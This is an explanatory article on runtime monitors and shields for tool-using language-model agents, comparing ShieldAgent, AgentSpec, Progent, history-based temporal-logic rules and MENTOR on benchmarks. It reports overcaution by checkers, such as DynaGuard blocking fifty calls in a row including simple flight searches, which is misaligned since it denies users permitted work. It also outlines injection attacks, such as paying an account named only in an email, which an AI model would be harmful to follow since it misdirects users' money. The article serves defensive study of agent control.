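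ShieldAgent's developers built a benchmark of 3,110 recorded runs, half safe and half unsafe, on six kinds of website. ShieldAgent classified about 91 per cent of the runs correctly and raised false alarms on 4.8 per cent of the safe ones. A check took more than 30 seconds on average, thousands of times longer than evaluating an AgentSpec condition.

The results were more modest with a live agent. On GitLab tasks, the share of completed tasks that complied with every policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so about half still involved a violation. The table shows the three systems side by side, but it can't be used to rank them because they faced different agents and dangers.

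| System | Test | Unsafe outcomes without the system | With it | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot | 0–79% of dangerous tasks, by category | 0% | Safe tasks: 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeeded | 3.9% | Reported as maintained |
| ShieldAgent | Six websites | 32–77% of completed tasks broke a policy | 20–49% | Not shown by these figures |

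The ShieldAgent figures count only completed tasks. If the checks made the agent give up on difficult tasks, compliance could rise without the agent behaving better on the tasks it completed.

### What a computed shield could do

The water tank's shield worked because an engineer could list everything the water level might do in the next second. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a browser and an email account, because a web page may contain anything and a colleague may reply in any way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying an entire system in advance as currently impractical when it contains a large language model, and recommends runtime checks as a complement.

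Without a model of what follows each call, a rule can't be used to predict whether a permitted call leads to danger. The household robot's rule works because pouring is itself the harmful step. Other harm comes from a combination of harmless steps. For example, an agent may read a confidential file for one good reason and later send an email for another, and only the two together leak the file. Checking each move separately could not limit the risk of the delivery drone's whole flight, even though its shield had exact probabilities, which rules for agents usually lack.

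The tank's shield also guaranteed that the controller always had a permitted action. A set of separately written rules does not guarantee this, so an agent can get stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DynaGuard, a language model used as the checker, blocked 50 calls in a row. It kept requiring user confirmation, which the manual required only for certain other actions, and it blocked even simple flight searches. In another test, a user without an urgent reason asked for business class. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy, and in five runs the agent booked nothing.

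### Rules over histories

One response is to write rules about the whole record of calls. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. The tank's valve rules similarly depended on when the valve had last switched.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on recorded runs. It began with five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion. On AgentDojo the rules caught 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also fired on 29.3 per cent of ordinary runs. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the rules fired on every action of these kinds, as a simple list of keywords would have done.

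A more specific rule did better. Two banking agents may make the same three calls, reading the inbox, fetching past transactions and sending money. One pays a supplier whose account appears in the transactions, and the other pays an account that appears only in the text of an email. The final call can't distinguish the two cases, but this rule can:

$$G\,\forall p\,\big(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow O\,\text{known}(p)\big).$$

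The rule allows a transfer to a payee $p$ only if $p$ has already appeared in the account data. The operator $O$ means "now or at some earlier moment".

This rule fired on 6 of the 25 ordinary banking runs, compared with 11 for the general payment rule, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. Across 700 ordinary runs with various models, it removed 75 false alarms and added none. It will still stop a legitimate first payment to a new supplier, though such a payment probably needs a person's approval anyway.

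The experiment involved no live agent, so it can't show what an agent would do after a block. The AgentDojo benchmark also gives the user no chance to approve an action, because the user writes only one message, at the start. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with more conversation, 52.5 per cent of the recorded runs had the user give explicit permission before the agent made a change.

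Kekatos and colleagues say that AgentSpec and Progent check only the current call. This understates AgentSpec, whose conditions can read earlier calls, although a programmer has to write the code for each case. Progent's rules can't read earlier calls and depend on a language model to rewrite them after each result. In Anand and colleagues' tests on software operations, that rewriting changed a call from blocked to allowed only once across all runs. In one task, the agent should have been allowed to install a program once it had passed the required checks.

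Rules about the past can block the last step of a harmful sequence if the earlier steps are in the record and somebody has written one that connects them. They still don't predict later steps, so they can't detect that the agent is approaching a point where every remaining option breaks some rule.

### Computing a shield from a manual

MENTOR (Anand and colleagues) restores part of that foresight by applying the method used for the tank to a company's written procedures, which describe far fewer situations than the agent could encounter. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and a program turns that translation into a game. The agent chooses a tool, and the environment determines any outcome that the manual's rules depend on, such as whether a journey is longer than 500 kilometres. The program then marks the tool calls after which a violation is unavoidable and those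 that bring the task closer to completion.

In the MENTOR example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. It allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seats are left. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without checking the distance, it gets a refusal and a suggestion to check first. The check returns 700 kilometres, so the agent may book a flight. If it tries to book business class when the user's request gives no urgent reason, MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. The agent may not declare the task finished until it has a confirmed booking.

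The researchers counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. With the shield, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 34 to 61 per cent on airline tasks and from 21 to 40 per cent on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 55 to 64 per cent on airline tasks and from 23 to 26 per cent on retail tasks. Either of Haiku's gains could be due to chance, since the standard errors were 6 to 8 points, but it also improved in the benchmark's other two domains. The shield raised task completion here because it helped agents follow the procedure as well as blocking mistakes.

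The guarantee covers only the game, and Anand and colleagues concede that their translation may miss or misread a requirement, even after a second model has tested it on invented examples. While the agent runs, another language model interprets free text, such as a written answer about distance, and a wrong label puts the shield in the wrong state, as a faulty level sensor did for the tank. In one benchmark, the shield also let agents stop after 25 calls even if they still had duties to complete, so that they would not run indefinitely. An agent can also follow a manual perfectly and still cause harm that the manual doesn't mention.

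### Predicting the next steps

Another approach is to estimate what an agent is likely to do next. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites one such system, ProbGuard, which monitors agents by probabilistic prediction.

A simple monitor could group similar situations from past runs and count the outcomes in each group. Suppose agents had opened customer records and started an email to an outside address in 200 runs, and 30 of those runs ended with the records leaving the company. The estimated risk would be 15 per cent. If the limit were 10 per cent, the monitor would ask for approval at that point, before the agent had written anything a rule could forbid.

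The drone's shield calculated the lowest risk the controller could still achieve, whereas these counts describe what earlier agents usually did. They may therefore no longer apply when a company installs a new model or gives the agent a new tool. They are also least reliable for rare sequences, where a written rule may be the only protection. An engineer could use predictions to decide when to ask a person, and fixed rules to block actions that must never happen.
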